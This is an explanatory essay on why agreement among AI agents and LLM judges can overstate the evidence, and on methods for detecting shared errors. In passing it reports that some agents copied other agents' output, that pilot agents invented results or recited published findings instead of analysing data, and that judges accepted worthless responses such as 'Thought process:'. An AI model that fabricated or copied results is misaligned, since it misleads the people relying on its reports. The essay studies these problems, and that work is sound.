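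If these three errors are unrelated and have standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 1, each estimate has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 1, or 2.25. Any two analysts share 1.25 of this variance, so their errors have a correlation of 1.25/2.25, or 0.56. By the formula for equally correlated sources, 150 analysts are worth only 1.8 independent analysts, who would each have collected their own data and had no choices in common.

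The 150 estimates would scatter with a standard deviation of 1, which reflects only individual choices. Treating this scatter as the whole error would give the average a standard error of 1/√150, or 0.08. The average's actual error has a standard deviation of 1.12, about 14 times as large. Much of the gap is easy to close, because the standard error that each analyst reports estimates the sampling error. Including it raises the average's standard error from 0.08 to 1.00.

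The effect of the common choice is still missing, and it cannot be measured from the 150 estimates. If its standard deviation were 2 instead of 0.5, the scatter of the estimates and the analysts' reported standard errors would be the same, but the average's error would have a standard deviation of 2.24.

### Where the agents disagreed

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on ten years of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A hundred agents used the Sonnet 4.6 model and fifty used Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses by estimating the yearly change in market efficiency, quoted spread, realised spread, trading volume, volatility and price impact. The experiment cost $1,558, whereas the study with 164 human teams took about 27 person-years.

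The researchers isolated the agents from each other for a reason. In trial runs without isolation, agents had found and copied other agents' output.

Much of the disagreement came from a few choices. For trading volume, 90 agents measured the dollar value of trades and found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 4.6% a year. Both answers can be right because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation among the 150 estimates, all of which were statistically significant. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 percentage points. Applying the formula for citation end points to the two groups gives 1/(0.6² + 0.4²), so the 150 agents carried out about 1.9 distinct analyses.

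The agents agreed much more closely about the quoted spread, the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller asks. All of them found that it narrowed, typically by 6.2% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.43 percentage points. The raw data show a decline of about the same size. The agents agreed closely because the instructions had defined the quoted spread exactly, which left them little to decide.

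The agents had more choice in how to test market efficiency, which they took to mean that price changes are unpredictable. Of the Sonnet agents, 87% used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next. Every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over longer and shorter intervals. Even agents that used autocorrelation could reach opposite results. Those that tracked its size regardless of sign typically found an increase of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a decrease of 0.6%.

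The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six hypotheses. Gao and Xiao conclude that agents built on several models may be more diverse than repeated runs of one model.

They also gave the first stage of the task to 35 Codex agents, which run on OpenAI's models. The two groups' typical estimates were the same for the quoted spread (−6.2% a year) and close for volatility (2.9% and 3.1%). But 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured trading volume in shares. Someone who saw only the Codex results would see near-unanimous evidence that trading had declined, and would have little reason to suspect that 60% of the Claude agents had found an increase.

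Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found similar clusters of estimates in a less specialised task. Across 480 attempts, six models from three companies analysed records of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. Even attempts with identical settings could produce different estimates, mainly because the models prepared the data differently, for instance in how they sorted records or handled missing values. Yet when the models' reappointment rates differed from a human analyst's, they were almost always lower. Comparing the models only with each other would not have revealed this shared tendency.

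### What all the agents did alike

All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated yearly changes by fitting a linear trend, either to the measure itself or to its logarithm. None averaged the relative changes from one period to the next, although 58% of the human teams in the earlier study had done so. That study covered a different market and mostly different hypotheses. Gao and Xiao also caution that they may have encouraged agents to fit trends by asking, in their instruction sheet, for an average change per year and a test of whether that change differed from zero.

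A second experiment suggests that the instructions do not fully explain the agreement. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave 158 runs of GPT-5.2 the same hypotheses and instructions as the human teams. The data were confidential, so the model wrote code from a description of them and the researchers ran it. On the two hypotheses for which they report every choice, all 158 runs fitted a trend, compared with 35% to 36% of the human teams. None of the runs corrected for outliers, although about a third of the human teams did.

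The GPT-5.2 and Claude agents chose the same kind of trend model, even though they come from different companies and only the Claude agents could explore the data. Mixing agents from the two companies would therefore have added variety in other choices, but not in the type of trend model.

Analytic choices can matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues recalculated the estimate from every human team and AI run using a standard menu of choices. For market efficiency, the median was then a rise of 3.5% a year for the AI runs and a fall of 4.8% for the human teams, mainly because they chose different trend models. The middle half of the AI estimates spanned 3.5 percentage points, compared with 28 for the human teams. Before the recalculation, the medians were much closer, at −0.2% for the AI runs and −1.1% for the human teams.

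The AI runs were not necessarily wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that averaging daily relative changes, as some human teams did, biases the yearly trend strongly downwards, and the AI runs avoided this. Their term "AI errors" means departures from what people do, and they take no position on which side is right. Menkveld (2026) also acknowledges that one can debate whether humans should be the standard. The agents' agreement on a choice does not show whether it is better or worse than the alternatives.

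A more worrying example involves the realised spread, which is roughly what traders earn for standing ready to buy and sell. Calculating it requires working out whether the buyer or the seller initiated each trade. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), an earlier report on the same experiment, notes that a standard method for doing this performs poorly for a fund that trades as fast as this one. The middle half of the agents' estimates of the realised spread spanned 5.3 points, mostly because the agents weighted trades differently. A reader could take this disagreement as a sign that they had explored the question from many sides, but none of the 150 agents checked how accurate its classification was, so their estimates could all share the same error.

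Gao and Xiao suggest that the spread among AI agents gives a plausible lower bound on the spread to expect among people. They reason that people would disagree wherever the agents do, and elsewhere too. Huang and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule. In the original estimates, the range spanned by the middle half of results was narrower for the AI runs than for the human teams on three hypotheses, about the same on one, and wider on two. For the share of clients' trades that used market orders, this range was 4.1 points for the AI runs and 0.8 for the human teams.

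Running more agents mostly repeats the same few analyses, so Gao and Xiao also developed a system that lists the possible choices directly. One agent proposes every alternative it can find for a published study, a second rejects those that are statistically invalid, and a third runs combinations of the rest. They applied the system to ten studies and obtained 1,755 estimates. For one study, all 216 combinations gave an effect in the published direction. For another, 95% did, but only 3% were also statistically significant.

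A list of this kind can still omit a choice that matters. When a model from another company repeated the whole procedure, it never proposed one of the controls that the original system had applied to one of the ten studies. That study's conclusion then held in 46% of the analyses, compared with 10% originally. If both systems had missed the control, they would have agreed on the higher figure, and comparing them would not have revealed the omission.

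### When the prompt is the common cause

Agents that work on the same task usually receive the same instructions, and any slant in the wording affects them all. Bertran and colleagues measured this effect by varying the wording. They ran 4,946 analyses with two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets: the football records, a trial of AI assistance in programming, and a long-running American election survey. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate so that agents could not disagree merely by measuring different things, as Gao and Xiao's agents did with trading volume.

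Each agent received one of five personas. One was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false, and one expected it to be true. The fourth included instructions to search for the most favourable defensible analysis. The fifth included a stronger version of those instructions and an order to maximise the evidence by any means.

The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher with the fifth persona than with the sceptical one for the election survey, and 66 points higher for the programming trial. Most of this difference came from telling agents to search for support, since merely expecting a hypothesis to be true or false had only a modest effect.

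In the three-part model, the effect of a persona is a common choice. Bertran and colleagues could detect it only because they compared groups with different personas. Suppose someone runs 100 agents with a single prompt and half of them support the hypothesis. The standard error of that share is 5 percentage points, but this measures only how much the share would vary if the same prompt were run again. Another prompt might move the share by several times as much.

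An AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected a third of them, including more than half of those with the two support-seeking personas. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses, and it rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and 26% to 48% of each other model's. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have favoured a model like itself, as the judges in Goel and colleagues' study did.

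The researchers added the auditor because, in pilot runs, some agents had invented their results and others had recalled the published findings of the football study instead of analysing the data. An agent that recalls the findings will agree with the original study and with every other agent that recalls them, but its report adds no evidence. This risk is greatest for famous datasets, where agreement with the literature is also easiest to mistake for a successful check. The researchers included the other two datasets partly because the models were less likely to have memorised their results.

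Agreement can be informative when a researcher wants to test the shared instructions themselves. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it for good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, which suggests that the decisions the team left out of its report made little difference to its result. The agreement is not evidence that the documented method was sound, because every agent started from it.

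### Agreement after contact

In the second stage of Gao and Xiao's experiment, each agent revised its report after receiving written reviews from two AI reviewers. Although 42% of the agents switched to a different measure, the spread of the estimates hardly changed for any hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. Each agent had received different criticisms and responded differently. Among the human teams in the earlier study, the spread fell by 47% over four stages of feedback and revision.

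In the third stage, every agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its work again. Among agents that converged on a measure, the spread of estimates fell by 80% to 99% from its original level. Across all agents, the range covered by the middle half of the estimates for the quoted spread narrowed from 0.43 points to 0.008. But the overall spread of estimates did not change for trading volume, and it grew for volatility and market efficiency, where agents adopted new methods from the top reports but applied them inconsistently.

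The agents seem to have converged largely by imitation. The clearest evidence comes from trading volume. Of the five top reports, two measured it in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. If the agents had been weighing the merits of the two measures, most of the switches would probably have gone in the same direction.

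The results for price impact are harder to interpret. Four of the five top reports used a trade-by-trade calculation, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used a common alternative, the Amihud ratio, switched to this method. The agents may have found the reports persuasive, or they may have copied them because the instructions described them as the highest rated and asked for a revised version. AI reviewers had chosen the top reports, so the agents may also have converged on the reviewers' preferences. Gao and Xiao did not test for this.

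The three-part model shows why such convergence can mislead. If all 150 analysts replace their estimates with the group's average, the spread disappears, but the average's error stays at 1.12. If they all copy one report instead, the spread also disappears, but the average's error rises to 1.5, the same as for a single analyst, because everyone now shares that report's individual error.

Copying a better report can help an agent whose own work was poor. But for the group's average to stay as accurate as it was before the copying, the individual part of that report's error would have to be no larger than 0.08. Reviewers would need to be extraordinarily good at picking reports to achieve this, and the sampling error and the common choice would still remain.

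Agreement that agents reach after reading each other's reports is therefore not corroboration. An agent that reads another's report could add evidence by checking the analysis and rejecting it if it is wrong, but the switches from dollars to shares and from shares to dollars suggest that few of these agents did so. The estimates they made before seeing each other's work are a better guide to how many separate analyses there were.

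## Can a hidden common cause be found when the right answer is unknown?

Researchers could count the effective votes in a panel of language models because they had an answer key, and climate scientists could compare their models with observations. People who consult many sources often have neither, so they have to judge from the answers alone whether the sources agree because they are right or because they share an error.

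Suppose several language models grade a large set of essays, and each grade is the sum of three terms:

quality + shared bias + individual noise

The shared bias, which might come from a tendency to reward length, varies from essay to essay but is the same for every grader. If the three terms are unrelated, the covariance between two graders' grades is the variance of quality plus the variance of the shared bias. We can estimate this sum from the grades, but not how much of it comes from quality and how much from bias.

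Suppose quality has a variance of 3 and the shared bias a variance of 1 in one set of essays, and these variances are swapped in another set. Individual noise has a variance of 1 in both. In either set, each grader's grades have a variance of 5, and any two graders' grades have a correlation of 0.8. But the correlation between their errors is 0.5 in the first set and 0.75 in the second, so even a very large panel is equivalent to only 2 independent graders in the first and 1.3 in the second.

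If all three terms are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the grades have the same distribution in both sets, and no statistic calculated from them can be used to tell the sets apart. The same problem arose with votes in the example of the two courts, whose voting records looked alike although one was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Solving it requires more information or an assumption. For instance, someone who knew that quality has a variance of 3 could subtract this from the covariance of 4 to find the variance of the bias.

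### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Editors of ancient texts usually have only copies of copies, and they use shared mistakes to work out how the manuscripts are related. Shared correct readings are weak evidence of who copied whom, because two careful scribes will agree wherever both preserved the original. But if two manuscripts lack the same line, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied a lost manuscript that lacked it. Editors can often recognise a mistake without the original because it spoils the grammar or the sense. They give less weight to slips that many scribes would make independently, such as skipping from one occurrence of a word to the next.

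*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this reasoning into a calculation for websites that copy from each other. Such copying can spread false reports widely. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs.

Suppose two sources are each right 90% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they give the same wrong answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/10, or 0.001. If one copies the other 80% of the time and otherwise answers independently, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 from copied errors plus 0.2 × 0.001 from coincidence, or about 0.08. The table gives the probabilities of all three possible outcomes.

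| Outcome on one question | Independent sources | One copies 80% of the time | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 0.81 | 0.882 | 1.1 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.001 | 0.080 | 80 |
| Different answers | 0.189 | 0.038 | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as about fifty shared right answers, and each disagreement divides the odds of copying by five.

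A shared wrong answer is weaker evidence of copying when sources tend to make the same mistake. If every source that errs on a question gives the same wrong answer, two independent sources share it with probability 0.01, and the ratio falls from 80 to about 8. If 90% of independent sources also get the question wrong, the ratio is only 1.1, the same as for a shared right answer on an ordinary question. The sources may then have agreed without copying, but their agreement is still misleading.

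This matters for language models, which often choose the same wrong option. Dong and colleagues offer two corrections. One replaces the 1/10 with the actual chance that two mistaken sources give the same answer, which someone has to know or estimate. The other treats a shared answer as weaker evidence of dependence the more likely the answer is to be true. But that probability is estimated from the sources, so a popular mistake will look likely to be true and will count as little evidence of dependence.

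The calculation also requires knowing which shared answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which sources copy and estimating which answers are right. They first estimate which sources copy, allowing that any shared answer could be right or wrong. They then count votes, weighting each source's vote by the probability that it did not copy from sources already counted. They treat the winning answers as true, estimate again which sources copy, and repeat the process until the winners stop changing.

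In their example, five websites list the employers of five researchers. The first site is right about everyone, and the fourth and fifth have copied the third with a few slips. A simple majority vote gets three researchers wrong. For one of these three, the last three sites give the same wrong employer and the first two give the right one. After the first round, the three wrong votes count as 1.24 in total and the two right votes as 1.3, so the right answer narrowly wins. In the second round, the procedure finds that the first two sites share only right answers, so the estimated probability that one copied the other drops from 87% to 18%, and their combined vote rises to 1.85. The procedure gets four of the five researchers right, and a version that also estimates each site's accuracy gets all five.

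Dong and colleagues then tried the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer-science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers. A simple vote gave the right authors for 71%, and copy detection raised this to 83%. Adding estimates of each shop's accuracy raised it to 87%, and allowing for similar spellings raised it to 89%. Being copied often was no sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right 58% of the time.

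The method can fail when the sources share few mistakes. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, Dong and colleagues added a source that invented a false answer and others that copied it. When the inventor was also wrong about half of the other questions and the copiers repeated everything, the method rejected the false answer even with a thousand copiers. When the inventor was right about everything else and the copiers repeated 80% of its answers, four added sources were enough to make the method accept the false answer. Making it accept five false answers took more than 700. A common cause that corrupts only one important answer is therefore very hard to detect this way.

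### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate how often each observer errs when the true answers are unknown, and apply their method to medical records. Toloka's software guide *DawidSkene* describes the method as alternating between two steps. One estimates how likely each possible answer is to be true, given the responses and each observer's error rates. The other uses those probabilities to update the error rates.

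A case with three sources shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half of the questions have the answer "yes" and half "no", and each source is equally accurate on both kinds. Let aᵢ be twice source i's accuracy minus 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect source. If the sources' errors are independent, the first two will agree on a share (1 + a₁a₂)/2 of the questions.

Suppose the first and second sources agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the first source is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second source and 70% for the third.

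When the right answer is unknown, estimating sources' accuracy from how often they agree requires two assumptions. The first is that the sources are usually right, because on yes-or-no questions, sources that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time agree as often as sources that are right 90%, 80% and 70%. The second is that their errors are independent given the truth, which is the assumption in doubt when someone suspects a common cause.

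If that assumption is false, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose all three sources are right 70% of the time, but the third is an exact copy of the second. The first source agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and the two copies always agree. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and 58% for the independent source.

With four or more sources, there are more agreement rates than accuracies to estimate, so a poor fit may reveal that two sources are copies. But a bias that affects every source may not cause a poor fit. If graders all respond to an essay's length and otherwise err independently, the method can fit their grades perfectly while measuring how well each one detects long essays rather than good ones.

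### Separating quality from a shared bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to language models used as judges, whose scores depend on quality and on other hidden factors, such as length or style. The method first calculates which pairs of judges remain linked when the other judges' scores are held fixed. It then separates a few direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model, from links that reflect a small number of hidden factors influencing many judges.

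Links between pairs do not fully determine these factors. Scores that depend on quality and length, for example, may fit equally well with two mixtures of them, such as "quality plus length" and "quality minus length". Zhao and colleagues offer two solutions:

- CARE-SVD assumes that the hidden factors are independent and of different strengths, and that the judges' sensitivities to one factor are uncorrelated with their sensitivities to another.
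- CARE-Tensor divides the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once quality and the other factor are known. It then analyses products of three scores, one from each group. These can determine the factors uniquely if each factor has distinct states, such as good and bad, but they contain no information if everything follows a normal distribution.

Neither solution works for the essays above, because every grader responds to quality and to the bias in the same proportion, so the two merge into a single factor. Either solution works only if the graders differ in that proportion.

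Once the factors are separated, someone must still decide which one represents quality. CARE-SVD normally picks the strongest. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking this choice against a few items that people have rated, or preferring a factor that affects many judges about equally. The second approach would favour a bias that all the judges share.

The tests used 11 to 20 small models as judges. On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the smallest average error. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority voting on one dataset, and the reduction relative to a plain average of the same scores is 9%. Across the six datasets, CARE-SVD's error was between 5% and 33% lower than the plain average's.

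CARE-Tensor was more accurate than majority vote on each of six datasets with two possible answers, by 3 to 21 percentage points. CARE-SVD did worse than majority vote on three of the datasets. Dawid and Skene's method also did worse on three, and on two of those it was right 55% of the time, compared with 70% for majority vote.

These gains depended partly on known answers, since Zhao and colleagues used 15% of the data to tune the method's settings. In a simulation where the confounding factor dominated the correlations between judges, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct grouping of judges and some labelled examples to identify quality.

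### Questions that have no right answer

A negative control tests the sources on questions with no right answer, so that knowledge cannot explain their agreement. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed language models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and made the models choose A, B, C or D for each one.

They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each model uses each letter, and 1 if they always agree. κ was as high as 0.35 for some pairs of models. If both models use the four letters equally often, this means they agree on 51% of strings instead of 25%. The pattern was similar whether they set the models to answer predictably or more randomly.

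Since κ corrects for any overall preference for certain letters, the models must have responded similarly to particular strings. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to shared tendencies acquired in training. The cause could also be trivial, because most of these strings probably contain a capital A, B, C or D, and the models may tend to pick a letter they have just seen. That tendency would hardly affect answers about medicine or history.

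The test shows that the models have something in common besides knowledge, but not how often this makes them wrong on the same real questions. A κ of zero would not have ruled out a common cause, because models that learned the same false claim about a drug may react differently to random characters. A control that resembles the real task is more informative. For example, graders could compare two identical copies of an essay to see if they share a preference for whichever comes first.

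### Asking what others will answer

Sources can also provide information about each other. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of others to agree. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg but also know the mistake is common, so they predict 80% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 92%, but only 80% choose it. "No" gets 20% instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule selects it.

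The rule works on a single question and requires no record of past accuracy. According to MIT, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting when people answered questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices. It relies on a minority who know the answer and expect others to get it wrong, and no such minority exists if a common cause misleads everyone.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this rule and four others on five open-weight language models. The other rules were a majority vote, the most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, and a vote weighted by how popular each model expected an answer to be. They asked each model every question 25 times at each of two levels of randomness. Each question had two possible answers. There were 100 questions each on general facts, common sense and future events, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert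 questions.

No rule for combining answers consistently beat a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. On the expert questions, the "surprisingly popular" rule raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 21% to 25% but lowered another's from 28% to 23%, differences of only one or two questions. With all five models' answers to these questions pooled, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time. On the other datasets, the opposite choice did about as well as guessing.

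Repeating a question also added little variety. Changing the level of randomness altered a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases, so 25 answers from one model count as far fewer than 25 independent sources.

The choice of questions makes these tests less decisive than they may seem. On questions about future events, single answers were right about half the time, so they contained little knowledge for any rule to extract. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions chosen because leading models failed them, so a wrong majority was likely from the start.

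The common-sense results also look odd, because one model's single answers were right 65% of the time but its majority answers only 41%. A drop that large would require the model's answers to be almost evenly split on many questions, yet its most common answers hardly ever changed between the two levels of randomness. Part of the drop may therefore come from the scoring. The results do show that these rules can't be relied on to correct a shared error, but they don't show that combining answers never helps when nobody can check them.

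### When unanimity is suspicious

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) argue that too much agreement can reveal a common cause. They consider witnesses who each try to pick out a criminal from a police line-up of six people. They assume, based on an experiment, that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% if not. They add a small chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out. In that case, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

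The table shows the probability of guilt after every witness has picked the suspect, starting from 50%.

| Witnesses, all in agreement | No line-up is biased | 1 in 10,000 is biased | 1 in 100 is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 97.7% | 59% |

If one line-up in a hundred is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks after three witnesses and never reaches 95%. If each witness recognises a guilty suspect only half the time, ten witnesses would almost never all identify the suspect in a fair line-up, but they would in 35% of biased ones. Their agreement is therefore mainly evidence of bias. The probability of guilt still never falls below the initial 50%, so the agreement doesn't count in the suspect's favour.

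Gunn and colleagues note that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty. They show that this rule could make sense if trials are sometimes biased, but acknowledge that judges who talk to each other are not independent.

The argument depends on honest sources disagreeing often. If witnesses picked a guilty suspect 95% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time, each further identification would raise confidence, because unanimity would be more common in fair line-ups than in biased ones. For the same reason, unanimity among accurate language models on easy questions is not suspicious. The argument also doesn't help detect a failure that leaves the usual amount of disagreement in place. Jurors who see misleading evidence, for example, may split 70 to 30 just as they would over sound evidence.

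Gunn and colleagues also assume that a bias affects either all the witnesses or none, and that it is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. They acknowledge that real biases vary in strength. Using the argument requires reasonable estimates of how often sound sources would disagree and how often a failure would make them agree.

When a test is repeated many times, even a very rare failure shared by all the repetitions can account for most of the remaining risk. Cryptographic software tests whether a number is prime by repeating a check that misses a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. Sixty-four repetitions should reduce the risk of a miss to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But they all run on the same computer, and Gunn and colleagues estimate that a memory error could disable the check with a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion over a month. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended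 risk. Error-correcting memory can reduce it because it acts on the common cause, but further repetitions cannot.

### Changing the suspected cause

An investigator can test a suspected common cause without knowing the right answer by changing the cause in a way that leaves the right answer the same. In the essay example, adding empty sentences makes an essay longer but no better. If all the graders then raise their grades, the increase measures their shared bias towards length.

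Zhao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on responses that other researchers had altered by adding emojis or a fake citation without changing the content. On a scale from 1 to 10, the judges' average score typically changed by 0.5 points for emojis and 0.3 for the citation. With CARE, the changes were about 0.4 and 0.2. These figures include both increases and decreases, so they may reflect some random variation between two rounds of scoring.

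Planting a known error is a stronger test because the tester knows the right answer. Zhao and colleagues had judges compare a correct reference answer with responses that contained little more than a semicolon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". Depending on the trick, the majority accepted between 44% and 67% of these worthless responses as correct. CARE-Tensor reduced this to between 0% and 50%.

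Planted errors can also show whether reviewers miss the same things. Suppose someone hides 20 errors in a set of reports, and each of five reviewers misses 30% of them. If they err independently, all five should miss a given error only 0.2% of the time, so the tester should expect no such case among the 20. If all five miss the same four errors, they share a blind spot. This test is limited because planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, or of a different kind.

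Researchers can also test a method by adding sources whose biases they know. Zhao and colleagues added two simple programs, designed to respond to length or to particular words, to a panel of ten language models and two people. CARE-SVD found a second factor that was strongest in one of the programs (0.74) and in a small Gemma model (0.60), which suggests that this model's scores also depended on length. The factor the method labelled as quality was much stronger in some language models (up to 0.80) than in the two people (0.34). The people may have scored less consistently, but the factor may also include preferences that only the models share.

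Someone testing AI agents that analyse data can change the prompt, as Bertran and colleagues did, or the model, as Gao and Xiao did. The tester can also change the data. Shuffling a dataset can remove any real effect, so agents that still agree they have found an effect must share an error. The tester could also give Gao and Xiao's agents simulated trades, where it is known whether the buyer or the seller acted first, and measure how often the agents misclassify them.

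Each change tests only the cause that someone thought to vary. Replacing one model with another cannot reveal a tendency they share, such as fitting linear trends, which both the Claude and the GPT-5.2 agents did.

### Which common causes can be found

The methods rely on different assumptions and so detect different kinds of dependence.

| Method | What it requires | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
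|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for shared mistakes | Varied wrong answers, some of them recognisable | Copying, even from an unseen source | A single copied error, or a mistake that tempts everyone |
| Dawid and Skene's method | Independent errors, and sources that are usually right | Differences in accuracy | A bias that all the sources share |
| CARE | Judges that differ in what they respond to, and a way to identify quality | Biases that are stronger in some judges than in others | A bias that always accompanies sensitivity to quality |
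| Negative controls | Questions with no right answer that resemble the real ones | Shared habits of response | Shared false beliefs about real subjects |
| "Surprisingly popular" voting | A minority that knows the truth and expects others to miss it | A common misconception | An error that no source has noticed |
| Suspicious unanimity | An estimate of how often sound sources disagree | Failures that force agreement | Failures that leave normal disagreement |
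| Interventions | A suspected cause that can be changed separately from the truth | The effect of that cause | Causes that nobody suspected |

Copying is the easiest kind of dependence to find if the copier has reproduced many errors. For shared methods, training or instructions, interventions give the most dependable evidence because they do not require guessing which part of the agreement comes from knowledge. If every source makes the same mistake on one question for a reason nobody has thought to vary, these methods are unlikely to find it, and only a separate check of the answer can reveal the mistake.

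## How should agreement among model outputs and evaluations be weighed?

When checking an answer directly is impossible or too expensive, someone relying on agreement can still estimate how much dependence among the sources weakens it as evidence. They can also test whether their conclusion would still hold if the dependence were stronger than estimated.

Suppose a city wants to know how many minutes a planned bus lane would cut from an average journey. Its staff collect estimates from twelve AI agents, six of which run on model A, three on model B and three on model C. The estimates average 4.6 minutes.

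### From twelve reports to an effective number

The staff should first decide what question to ask and how to combine the answers, because the effective number depends on both. They choose a plain average. If they were holding a vote on whether to build the lane, they would instead need to know how often the models' verdicts are wrong together.

They then record the model and version that produced each report, the prompt, the data and documents used, and whether the agent had seen other reports. A report that only restates another should get no weight. If agents revised their reports after reading each other's, the staff should go back to the earlier drafts. Here the agents worked separately, but all used the same traffic survey.

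The next step is to measure how the same models err on similar questions with known answers, such as how past bus lanes in other cities affected journey times. The agents should share one survey for each lane, as they did for the planned one, or the test will miss errors that a shared survey causes. The results should also be too recent to appear in the models' training data.

Suppose the errors on these past lanes average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. (If they did not average zero, the staff should subtract the average error from the new estimates, since correlation does not reveal a constant bias.) The errors have a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same model and 0.4 between different models. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive a formula for such groups:

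n / [1 + (g − 1)ρ_same + (n − g)ρ_different]

Here n is the number of reports and g is the group size averaged over reports. Six of the 12 reports are in one group of six, and the other six are in two groups of three, so g is 4.5. The effective number is 12/(1 + 3.5 × 0.8 + 7.5 × 0.4), or 1.8.

Twelve more runs of model A would lower this to 1.5, because A's share of the average would rise from half to three quarters. The staff can avoid the problem by averaging within each model first, then averaging the three results. The twelve original reports are then worth 1.81 independent ones, and the extra runs raise this to 1.82. A single report from each model would already be worth 1.67. This weighting makes sense if the models are about equally accurate, but it would give too much influence to a model much worse than the others.

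The correlations are estimates, so the effective number needs an interval. One way to get it is to draw a random sample of past questions, with replacement and equal in size to the original set, recalculate the effective number, and repeat many times. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did so 10,000 times for its panel of nine models and obtained a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31 around the estimate of 2.18. The estimate stabilized at about 200 items. If the city's interval for the correlation between models runs from 0.3 to 0.5, the effective number for the plain average lies between 1.6 and 2.0.

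Finally, the staff should show how the conclusion changes if the correlation is higher. If the twelve reports were independent, the 95% interval for the time saved would be 2.9 to 6.3 minutes. The table gives results for more realistic correlations, with the correlation within each model held at 0.8.

| Correlation between models | Effective number, plain average | After 12 more runs of A | Averaging within models first | Minutes saved, plain average of 12 |
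|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 to 8.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 to 9.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.3 to 9.5 |

The interval includes zero once the correlation between models reaches 0.47. A correlation that high is consistent with the past questions, so the reports do not rule out that the lane would save no time.

### Using the pattern of votes

A majority vote ignores which judges agree. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) try to extract more information from the pattern of votes. They use Ising models, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Here language models take the place of the atoms, and each votes 1 or 0 on an item, for example on whether a response is good.

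For each possible true label, the model gives every pattern of votes a probability proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

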